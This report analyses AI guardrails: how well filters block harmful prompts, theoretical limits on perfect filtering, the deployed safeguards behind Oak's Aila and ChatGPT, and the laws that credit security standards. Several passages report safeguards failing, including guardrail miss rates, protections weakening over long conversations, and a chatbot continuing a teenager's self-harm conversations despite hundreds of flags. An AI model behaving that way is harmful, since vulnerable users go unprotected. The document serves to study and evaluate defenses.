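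One of those guardrails, a version of Llama Guard, let 40% of the attempts through, but only 20% ended in a hazard because the robot didn't always carry out the instruction. The miss rate therefore overstated the remaining harm in this test. The guardrail prevented more than half of the hazards, but a one-in-five chance of a fire is still far too high for a robot in somebody's home. Letting the guardrails see the robot's camera images made them worse, with hazard rates of 29–34%.

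A comparison of systems with and without a guardrail can mislead if the systems also differ in other ways. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, studied AI agents negotiating hotel bookings. The guardrails were two marketplace rules, not purchased filters. At first the rules seemed to increase the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 87, 35 and 29 points for three sizes of model, but the agents with the rules had also used a better format for making offers. When every agent used the same format, the effects were +7, −14 and +24 points. A firm could likewise credit a guardrail with the effects of a chatbot upgrade if it made both changes in the same week.

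### What a proof of imperfection proves

Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. He builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which, roughly, any fixed set of rules for proving mathematical statements leaves some true ones unproved. Vassilev reasons that because language is endlessly ambiguous, some prompts will get past any fixed set of rules.

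Vassilev's conclusion is plausible for any filter a firm would want to use, but the proof doesn't establish it. Vassilev shows that it is impossible to prove that no program below a certain length can output a particular prompt. The unprovable claim is about the prompt's complexity, not whether it breaks a policy, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its complexity. For example, an impractical filter that blocks everything would stop every harmful prompt.

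Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a perfect guardrail as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, if a model can produce any possible text, a perfect guardrail exists only when some algorithm can decide for every text whether it breaks the policy. The guardrail would itself be such an algorithm, because its decision to block or pass a text would show whether that text breaks the policy.

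For some policies, no algorithm can classify every program correctly. For example, a policy might forbid any program that deletes files when run. A program could carry out a calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends. A classic result in computer science is that no algorithm can tell, for every calculation, whether it will end. Any guardrail for this policy must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. If it blocks every forbidden program, it must also block infinitely many allowed ones.

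A guardrail can make infinitely many mistakes whether customers see them often or rarely. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only seven are among the first million whole numbers. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error, and that guardrails can still be accurate enough for ordinary use. The theorem also does not rule out a perfect filter for a simple policy, such as a list of banned phrases. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter is possible in principle for any fixed policy, because someone could list every forbidden text, though the list would be too long to make in practice.

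It does follow that a vendor can't honestly promise perfect enforcement of every policy about what a text means or does. Amer and colleagues recommend that such rules specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and type of attacker, instead of requiring that a system "never" produce something. Vassilev advises defenders to keep looking for prompts that get past their guardrails and to update the guardrails as they find them. That advice is sound even though the proof has a gap.

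Amer and colleagues also show that a check on actions can sometimes work perfectly when a check on text can't. Software that can see and stop each action before it happens can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly. For example, a retailer can't be sure that a text filter will catch every message in which its chatbot promises an improper refund. But if every refund has to go through one tool, a simple check on that tool can reject every refund above $200.

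## AI guardrails in deployed systems

How much harm a guardrail prevents in real use depends on its benchmark scores and on other factors, such as what people type and what the firm does when the guardrail flags something. None of the studies discussed so far compares incidents at firms that bought a guardrail with incidents at similar firms that didn't. The closest substitutes are operators' accounts of their own systems and public records of safeguard failures.

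### Aila, a lesson planner for teachers

Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies lesson materials to British teachers, launched an AI lesson-planning assistant called Aila in September 2024. Its lessons are for pupils aged 5 to 16. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, describe how Oak tried to make it safe. Aila ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has filters of its own, but Oak didn't think those were enough for classrooms and added four layers:

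- Written instructions tell the model what is suitable for each age and subject.
- An input filter looks for attempts to manipulate the model and stops those messages from reaching it.
- A second AI system checks each section of a lesson as Aila writes it.
- The teacher is expected to review the lesson before using it.

The second AI system receives neither the teacher's request nor Aila's instructions, so they can't influence its scores. It scores each section from 1 to 5 on a list of possible problems, with 5 meaning no concern. Any lower score in a "toxic" category, such as encouraging self-harm or making weapons, blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts Oak's staff. A lower score in a milder category, such as upsetting language, only shows the teacher a warning. Every score therefore has a fixed consequence, unlike in the inspect-only modes that some commercial guardrails offer.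 Oak deliberately made the checker oversensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless lessons.

Before launch, Oak compared the checker's verdicts with human judgments of lessons that its own teachers had written. It also took part in red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. After launch, it tested the guardrails again on about 45,000 lessons that users made and more than 1,000 that Oak generated. Technical and subject experts reviewed lessons from both sets. They found problems with lessons on events too recent for the model to know about, such as the 2024 American election, and on topics that schools teach outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor skills.

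The review also showed that a test can easily misrepresent a live system. When Oak ran the checker on finished lessons, its verdicts often differed from those it had given while teachers were working. For example, the checker might block a lesson as toxic after seeing only the title "weapons of mass destruction", when the finished version could be a religious studies lesson for 15- and 16-year-olds on the ethics of such weapons, which deserves only a warning. Oak had to feed lessons to the checker piece by piece to reproduce live use. The lessons Oak generated itself were also too tame, because no teacher had steered them away from the curriculum.

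The paper is a useful account of how to build and test guardrails, but it doesn't establish how well they work. Clark and colleagues don't report the checker's error rates, how many lessons it blocked, or whether any unsuitable lesson reached a class. They also have no figures for Aila without the added layers. Teachers may catch most of what the software misses, in which case the software adds little, or they may read less carefully because they trust it.

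### ChatGPT before and after an update

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's own rules became 65% to 80% less common in live use after the update. The table compares that estimate with the company's other two measurements. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's published scores. For example, compliance on the self-harm test rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%.

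| Subject of the conversation | Fall in bad responses, live traffic | Fall in failures, automated test | Fall in bad responses, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had already described the August version as better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians' figures should have been larger, but they are smaller in every row. This may be because the clinicians judged especially difficult conversations. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All three measurements point to a real improvement, but its size depends heavily on who does the grading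 and which conversations they grade.

The comparison provides little evidence about guardrails in particular because OpenAI retrained the model, sent some conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks, all at around the same time. Better responses presumably help people in crisis, but the company counted only responses and didn't measure how many people came to harm before or after the update.

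Later figures are hard to compare with these. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A 95% score can't rise by half, so the tests or the models must have differed a great deal. OpenAI also measured the 2026 gains in simulated conversations. The update lets ChatGPT carry short safety notes from one conversation to the next, so a worrying remark can affect how it answers an ordinary-looking question later.

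### Flags without intervention in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

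If those numbers are right, poor detection doesn't explain the lack of intervention. Even a rule with a 90% confidence threshold would have been triggered 23 times. The failure resembles Target's failure to act on alerts in 2013, except that the complaint doesn't describe any staff assigned to review what the system detected.

The lawyers also allege that the software missed a photo Raine uploaded on the day he died, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk even though months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. A better image classifier might have caught it, but would have made no difference to the 377 messages the software did flag.

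Their third allegation is about the system's design. ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. The complaint says that OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The lawyers contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT refused requests for the text of a book. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) instead describes models trained since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people toward help. There is a case for staying in the conversation, since a flat refusal could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, but the chatbot then has to keep responding safely for as long as the conversation lasts.

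OpenAI concedes that this was a weakness. In the same post, it says that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, and that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. The complaint cites test results from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked single questions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns, so a firm that looked only at the first result would have thought the problem was solved.

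OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its court filing, the company said that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it other people had ignored his cries for help, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing."

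Both sides' counts could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still continued a conversation it should have stopped. Neither count shows what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or if somebody had alerted his parents.

It also matters when the flags were created. The complaint attributes the photo's score to a moderation service that OpenAI also offers to outside developers. If the lawyers ran the transcripts through that service afterward, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its systems recorded at the time. Courts may settle such questions. California has coordinated several suits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

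This safeguard was OpenAI's own, so the case is only indirect evidence about products that firms buy. A buyer may be in a weaker position than OpenAI was, since a filter that judges each message separately would miss a pattern that builds up over months unless the buyer's own software tracked it. After the suit, OpenAI began alerting parents when it determines that a teenager may be in distress, so a parent can now act on what it detects.

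### A ban without a call to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged an account for "furtherance of violent activities," according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but did not do so. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

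In this case, the software detected the problem, people discussed it and the company took some action, but it did not alert the police. The Standard reports that the account didn't meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral, which was a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others." It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of overruling recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the same failure, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

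A ban enforces the company's usage policy by stopping one account from misusing the chatbot, but it does nothing to stop a person who is planning violence. Nobody knows whether calling the police would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI said within weeks that it had already changed its policy and would now refer such a case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The drawback of a lower threshold is that the police will hear about more people who were never going to hurt anyone. An outsider can't judge from one terrible case whether the old threshold was unreasonable. That would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and how many of their owners later became violent.

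The number of cases makes these decisions harder. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In August 2025 the company said it sent threats against others to human reviewers but didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### Harm outside the categories

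Safeguards miss some harms because they weren't designed to detect them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its early work had concentrated on acute self-harm. In its example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock, and ChatGPT might treat this as a game and encourage it. The message doesn't mention self-harm, so a self-harm filter could work perfectly and still let the exchange through.

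These gaps weren't small. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. The company was only then adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. It warns that these estimates could change significantly because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

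Firms that use AI for ordinary business have similar gaps. Burt and colleagues mention a chatbot that reveals one customer's confidential information to another, and one that treats some groups of people worse than others. Koch points out that an agent's steps can each look harmless but together produce an unacceptable result, and that filtering usually can't make an agent safe if it has access to too many tools. In that case the problem is how the firm built the system, and buying a better filter is the wrong fix.

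### Why incident reports can't give a rate

A count of how many cases like these involved guardrails can't be turned into a rate without data on how many systems are in use and which of them have guardrails.

Suppose 10,000 systems are in use, and a database lists 30 incidents at systems with guardrails and 10 at systems without them. If 9,000 systems have guardrails, the incident rate is 0.33% with a guardrail and 1% without, so the guarded systems look three times as safe. If only 5,000 have guardrails, the rates are 0.6% and 0.2%, and the guarded systems look three times as dangerous. Laws that require firms to report incidents would make the list more complete but wouldn't show how many systems have guardrails.

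Saying that a system "has a guardrail" is too vague to be useful, because investigators would also need to know the product's settings and whether it could block anything. Koch proposes a good test of a firm's records: an outsider should be able to work out later which rule fired, whether the guardrail ran, and who was responsible for the decision. Some of this is publicly known for the two OpenAI cases, but only because of lawsuits, journalists and the company's own statements.

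Incidents also come to light haphazardly. According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if the family hadn't searched Adam Raine's devices. The number of lawsuits doesn't show how many incidents there were either, because several suits can concern the same conduct. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, but their suits shouldn't be counted as eight independent pieces of evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the suits were coordinated, used the same lawyers and shared long identical passages.

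Incident reports don't include harms that a guardrail prevented. A firm can count blocked messages, but some of those would not have led to harm. Aila's religious studies lesson would be logged as a toxic lesson stopped, although the finished lesson would have been suitable for the class.

Insurers know how many clients they have, so they could calculate incident rates for guardrails, as Marsh McLennan did for other security controls. They would need to ask each client which product it runs, on which systems and in which mode. Those rates could still reflect a selection effect. An operator could avoid this by switching a guardrail on for randomly chosen customers and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. Such a test would be indefensible for a safeguard against suicide, but a retailer could reasonably run one on a filter for misquoted refund policies.

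## What regulators accept as proof of AI safety

Hardly any firm has measured harm with and without its guardrail, so lawmakers have to decide how much credit to give for paperwork. None of the laws discussed here treats an installed guardrail as proof that an AI system is safe. Several give credit for following a written standard, but they differ in how much credit they give and what a firm has to prove to get it.

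### Five kinds of legal credit

Suppose a retailer's chatbot shows one customer another customer's address, although the retailer had followed a recognized security standard. How much the standard helps depends on the law:

- Under a **mandate**, the retailer had to follow the standard anyway. It avoids a penalty for noncompliance, but the customer may still be able to sue.
- Under a **presumption of conformity**, the regulator assumes that the retailer met its legal duties unless there is evidence that it didn't.
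- Under a **safe harbor**, the retailer escapes some liability altogether, even though its security failed.
- If compliance is a **mitigating factor**, the retailer is still liable but pays a smaller penalty.
- With **no special credit**, the retailer can describe its precautions to the court like any other evidence.

Whether a standard works matters more when meeting it earns more credit. An insurer that gives too large a discount for a useless certificate loses its own money, but when a legislature grants a safe harbor for one, the victims of the next breach bear the loss.

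### Payment-card rules in state law

Three US states wrote card security into law between 2007 and 2010, and each did it differently.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Access Devices; Breach of Security* forbids businesses to keep a card's security code, PIN verification number or full magnetic-stripe data after a payment has gone through, or for more than 48 hours afterward if it was a debit payment with a PIN. A business that breaks this rule and then has a breach must reimburse banks for costs such as replacing cards. The statute doesn't mention PCI DSS or exempt businesses that comply with it from liability. Its single rule is easy to check after a breach, because it depends on whether the forbidden data was on the merchant's computers. The rule also has an obvious way of reducing harm, since thieves can't steal data from a merchant that hasn't kept it.

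Nevada adopted the whole Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), as InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) explains. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information*, a business that accepts cards must comply with the current version of PCI DSS. The business owes no damages for a breach if it complied and the breach didn't result from gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

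The Washington State Legislature's *Liability of processors, businesses, and vendors* covers payment processors, certain vendors, and merchants with more than six million card transactions a year. If a merchant or processor fails to take reasonable care and this causes a breach, it must pay banks' costs of replacing Washington residents' cards. But it owes nothing under this law if the stolen data was encrypted or if it passed a PCI assessment within the year before the breach. The assessment is "nonrevocable" for this purpose, so a merchant keeps this protection even if an investigator later finds that it wasn't compliant.

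The difference between the Nevada and Washington shields could decide most cases. Verizon claimed that none of the firms it investigated was fully compliant when it was breached. If Nevada's courts judged compliance as strictly as Verizon's investigators did, Nevada's shield would protect almost no one. But about a fifth of the victims in an earlier Verizon report had passed their last assessment, and those that had passed recently enough would have met Washington's test. Target would have met it too, because it passed its assessment about two months before its 2013 breach.

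Washington's rule is more predictable for merchants, but it protects them for a year after a pass that may be weak evidence of their security by the end of that year. The protection blocks only the banks' claims under this law, so a merchant can still face other lawsuits.

### The conditions in the Wyndham order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, attached more conditions to its settlement with the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers had breached Wyndham three times and exposed the card details of hundreds of thousands of people. The settlement requires Wyndham to have a PCI audit every year for 20 years (FTC, 2015). If Wyndham obtains the necessary certifications, the FTC treats it as having met the order's requirement to run a full security program.

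The Wyndham consent order was the first FTC data-security order with a safe harbor, according to Ropes & Gray's *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015). To qualify for it, Wyndham must pass a PCI audit that also certifies that the company treats its franchisees' networks as untrusted. The FTC considered it essential to address the risk from those networks because the breaches had come through connections between the hotels and Wyndham's data center.

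The auditor must be qualified, independent and free of conflicts of interest. Wyndham loses the protection if it misleads the auditor. After any breach of more than 10,000 card numbers, it must also give the FTC an assessment of what happened.

These conditions address several problems that breach investigations have exposed. Target's assessor had looked at the part of the network that handled card data, while the thieves entered through another part. Wyndham's auditor has to look at the route that hackers had used. But Wyndham still obtains its own audits, and the FTC negotiated these terms with one company after three breaches. Applying them to thousands of firms would require a regulator to learn how each firm was likely to fail.

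### Ohio's safe harbor

Ohio's law took effect in November 2018 and applies to businesses in general. Under *Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code, a business qualifies if it creates, maintains and complies with a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The code's *Reasonable conformance* section lists the acceptable frameworks and refers to their current versions, so a program written years ago may no longer qualify.

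The business gets an *affirmative defense*, which means it must prove it met the conditions. LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* explains that the defense applies to tort claims (suits over a wrongful injury, such as negligence) alleging that poor security controls caused a data breach.

The Ohio law firm Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs (2018) points out that a merchant must conform to another listed framework as well as PCI DSS. The firm adds that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so a business may find it hard to prove that it conformed.

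That second difficulty benefits the public because a firm that bought written policies and ignored them doesn't qualify. The law requires a firm to comply with its own program. But even a firm that follows its program can't be sure it qualifies until a court has examined the program, probably years later. Merchants in Washington know they qualify as soon as they pass an assessment.

### Do safe harbors improve security?

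LexisNexis presents Ohio's law as an incentive to adopt good practices rather than a punishment for breaking a particular set of rules. The argument is reasonable because security spending often protects customers more than it protects the firm, so firms spend too little, and a legal shield gives them their own reason to spend more. The law also gives small firms a definite target, whereas "reasonable care" can be hard to interpret without a lawyer.

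The incentive's effect depends on what else the firm could have bought. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a breach each year and would owe its customers $1 million if one occurred. Complying with a checklist would cost $70,000 and cut the chance to 8%. Without a safe harbor, compliance saves only $20,000 in expected damages, so the firm doesn't comply. If a safe harbor removes liability for compliant firms, compliance saves the full $100,000, so the firm complies and breaches become a fifth less likely.

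Now suppose the firm could also spend $30,000 on a control that isn't on the checklist but halves its chance of a breach. Without a safe harbor, the firm buys that control and skips the checklist, because this option has the lowest total expected cost, $80,000. Its chance of a breach falls to 5%. With a safe harbor, the checklist alone is cheapest, at $70,000, and leaves the firm with an 8% chance of a breach. The safe harbor has made a breach more likely, and customers now bear $80,000 a year in expected losses.

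The example leaves out the firm's own losses from a breach, such as lost business, which would give the firm some reason to buy the extra control anyway. In Lee and colleagues' model, too, a standard does less for security when compliance reduces liability.

A safe harbor is therefore easiest to defend when the standard covers the measures that matter most, and when firms would otherwise neglect them. Guardrails don't currently meet the first condition. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, one guardrail caught about 95% of harmful requests and another caught 18%. A law that shielded any firm with a guardrail from liability would cover buyers of both and give them no legal reason to choose the better one.

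Lawmakers could require a more thorough audit instead of a checklist. *Cyber Insurance, Audit, and Policy* (Hanson and Straub, 2026) distinguishes compliance audits, which check an organization against a standard, from risk-based audits, which focus on what could harm that organization most. It recommends using both to help insurers set prices, and notes that insurers often rely on checklists that clients fill in themselves and nobody verifies.

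A risk-based audit of the retailer's chatbot might start with improper refunds and leaked addresses, while a generic checklist might cover only whether the retailer filters toxic language. But a risk-based audit costs more and leaves firms less certain about what they must do to pass. Hanson and Straub's literature search found only five relevant articles, so their recommendation rests more on reasoning than on evidence that such audits reduce losses.

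### Europe's presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act gives its main credit through a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, a high-risk AI system that follows a *harmonized standard* is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonized standards at the European Commission's request, and a standard creates the presumption only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't create the presumption just because the standard is international and about AI.

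A system can be presumed to conform without an outsider having checked it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system. Some biometric systems need an outside body, particularly if the provider hasn't fully applied harmonized standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the checks that already exist for those products. A declaration of conformity for a hiring tool may therefore rest on a self-assessment, much like the questionnaire that small merchants fill in for PCI DSS.

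Most high-risk requirements were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. Under the proposal, the requirements would start no later than December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, although its provider must still make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. For high-risk systems, a guardrail could help a provider meet requirements such as robustness, but buying one isn't enough to satisfy them. A guardrail could also count as a mitigating factor when authorities set a fine, because under Article 99 they must consider the technical and organizational measures the firm had in place.

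The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that most chatbots run on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers of the most powerful ones have to evaluate them under standardized protocols. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Ansari found that the training thresholds used in the EU, the United States and Britain create no duties covering what happens each time a model answers a request, which is when a guardrail operates. A buyer can still benefit from these rules, because the Act requires model providers to give technical information to companies that build on their models.

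### Texas and Colorado on risk frameworks

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm. It also gives firms a defense if they discover their own violation through methods such as testing, including red-teaming. An internal review also qualifies, provided that the firm substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

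In Texas, a firm needs to find the problem as well as adopt a framework to have a complete defense. A guardrail might help the firm find it if somebody reads the guardrail's log and investigates what it flagged.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and presumed that they had done so if they followed the Act's specific rules. It also gave a defense to firms that found and fixed a violation while complying with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the Act's start from February to June 30, 2026, and debate over rewriting it continued. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to design such a law than as a guide to what firms in Colorado must do now.

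The defense in the 2024 text shows how regulators can limit the credit they give a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, so a certified firm could still have a hiring tool that discriminates. To use the defense, the firm would also have had to discover and correct the discrimination.

### Illinois and the new verification organizations

Several American laws and bills would instead have outsiders examine AI. Many use the term *independent verification organization* for an expert body that a government licenses or approves to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the measures as of October 2026, and the table gives the main ones.

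| Measure | Status | Who has to be examined | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier AI developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody | Evaluators can apply for state designation |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot with up to five verification organizations | Verified companies can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases |
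| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Nobody | The state could revoke an evaluator's license if its methods became obsolete |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | The Commerce Department would license the evaluators |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Frontier models, twice a year | Evaluators would be immune from suits except for willful misconduct |

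Illinois's law is the only one of the three enacted measures in the table that requires an audit. It applies to the companies that build the most advanced models, and the audits concern catastrophic risks. The law imposes no duty on a bank or retailer that buys a guardrail for its chatbot. A retailer also can't treat its model supplier's audit as evidence about its own refund bot, because the audit doesn't examine how the retailer configured the bot or which tools the bot can use.

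Connecticut's pilot comes closest to giving ordinary firms credit for an outside check. The "evidentiary support" it offers seems weaker than a safe harbor, because a court can still weigh the verification against other evidence. That much credit is sensible for a method with no track record, especially if the court learns exactly what the evaluator tested.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures focus too much on frontier developers and catastrophes. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an event that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Leaked addresses and discriminatory hiring tools would fall far below that threshold. They think an evaluation should cover a particular version of a system in a particular use, and a good result shouldn't carry over to another use.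 For example, the same model might need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

One difficulty with this approach is that AI systems change quickly. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, so a yearly test of one version could miss the next five. Fathom, an organization that promotes these verification bodies, adds in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the same input can produce different outputs by chance. It therefore argues for continuous, repeated evaluation. This would make the results more useful but cost much more than a yearly audit.

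### Who chooses, pays and rechecks the evaluator

AI companies currently control most outside evaluations of their models, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The companies decide whether to be evaluated, and often choose and pay the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted from one agency could go to another. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Disagreements over publishing the findings soon followed.

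The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions in a 2025 standard, AEF-1. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to the model, payment that depends on the result, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues cite similar guidance that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative directly own its shares.

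These conditions would stop some obvious abuses. But an evaluator with full access, a fixed fee and no shares could still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became much more honest when factories could no longer choose their auditor, auditors were paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. AEF-1's conditions on pay and recusal don't by themselves make any of these changes.

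Kalkar and colleagues' proposal resembles the Gujarat reforms. AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator only for a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. A separate body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. Evaluators couldn't sell advice on fixing the problems they found. They could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a pass by withholding information.

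The table compares this proposal with the older safe harbors on the points where certification has failed before.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor? | Does anyone recheck the result? | What happens after an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's card law | The merchant | No; the pass is nonrevocable | The shield stays in place |
| Ohio's cybersecurity law | The law requires no audit | A court, if somebody sues | The firm must prove that it followed its program |
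| Wyndham order | Wyndham | No routine recheck, but Wyndham loses its protection if it misled the auditor | Wyndham reports large card breaches to the FTC |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | An independent fund administrator | Yes, including random checks | A reserve pays for investigation and retesting |

Random rechecks could expose copied reports like those alleged in the Delve case, but they would expose weak tests only if the reviewers used better ones. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many questions about AI still have no reliable test, and that most of the institutions they describe don't exist yet. Some of the coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, and those organizations would benefit from compulsory fees.

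Control over the fund matters too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry group, would organize the first payments. This could start sooner than a compulsory system, but companies could stop contributing if they disliked the findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose that neither companies nor evaluators govern the fund. Britain's financial regulator already uses a simpler arrangement. It can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay for the review.

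Even the most careful of these designs wouldn't show whether verification reduces harm. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to monitor incidents and publish common failures without naming companies. To estimate an effect, researchers would also need incident rates for verified systems and similar unverified ones. When setting up a pilot, a legislature could require firms to report this data, which would be far easier than reconstructing it later.

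### FTC cases against overstated claims

Regulators can also act against a vendor that promises more than its product delivers. The closest precedent for guardrails is accessiBe, which sold a website plug-in called accessWidget. The company said the plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, technical criteria for making sites usable by people with disabilities. It advertised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year.

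The FTC alleged that the plug-in didn't make all of its users' sites compliant. It also accused accessiBe of presenting articles and reviews as independent without disclosing its ties to the reviewers. The case settled for $1 million, and the FTC's *accessiBe Inc* dates the final order to April 2025. The order bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make or keep any site compliant. Like the other FTC cases described here, this one was settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

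Evolv Technologies sold AI scanners to detect weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that the company falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Guardrail buyers face the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms when they change a threshold. In November 2024, the FTC asked a court to approve a settlement that would let certain schools cancel their contracts (FTC, 2024). That remedy may be worth more to a buyer than a fine paid to the government.

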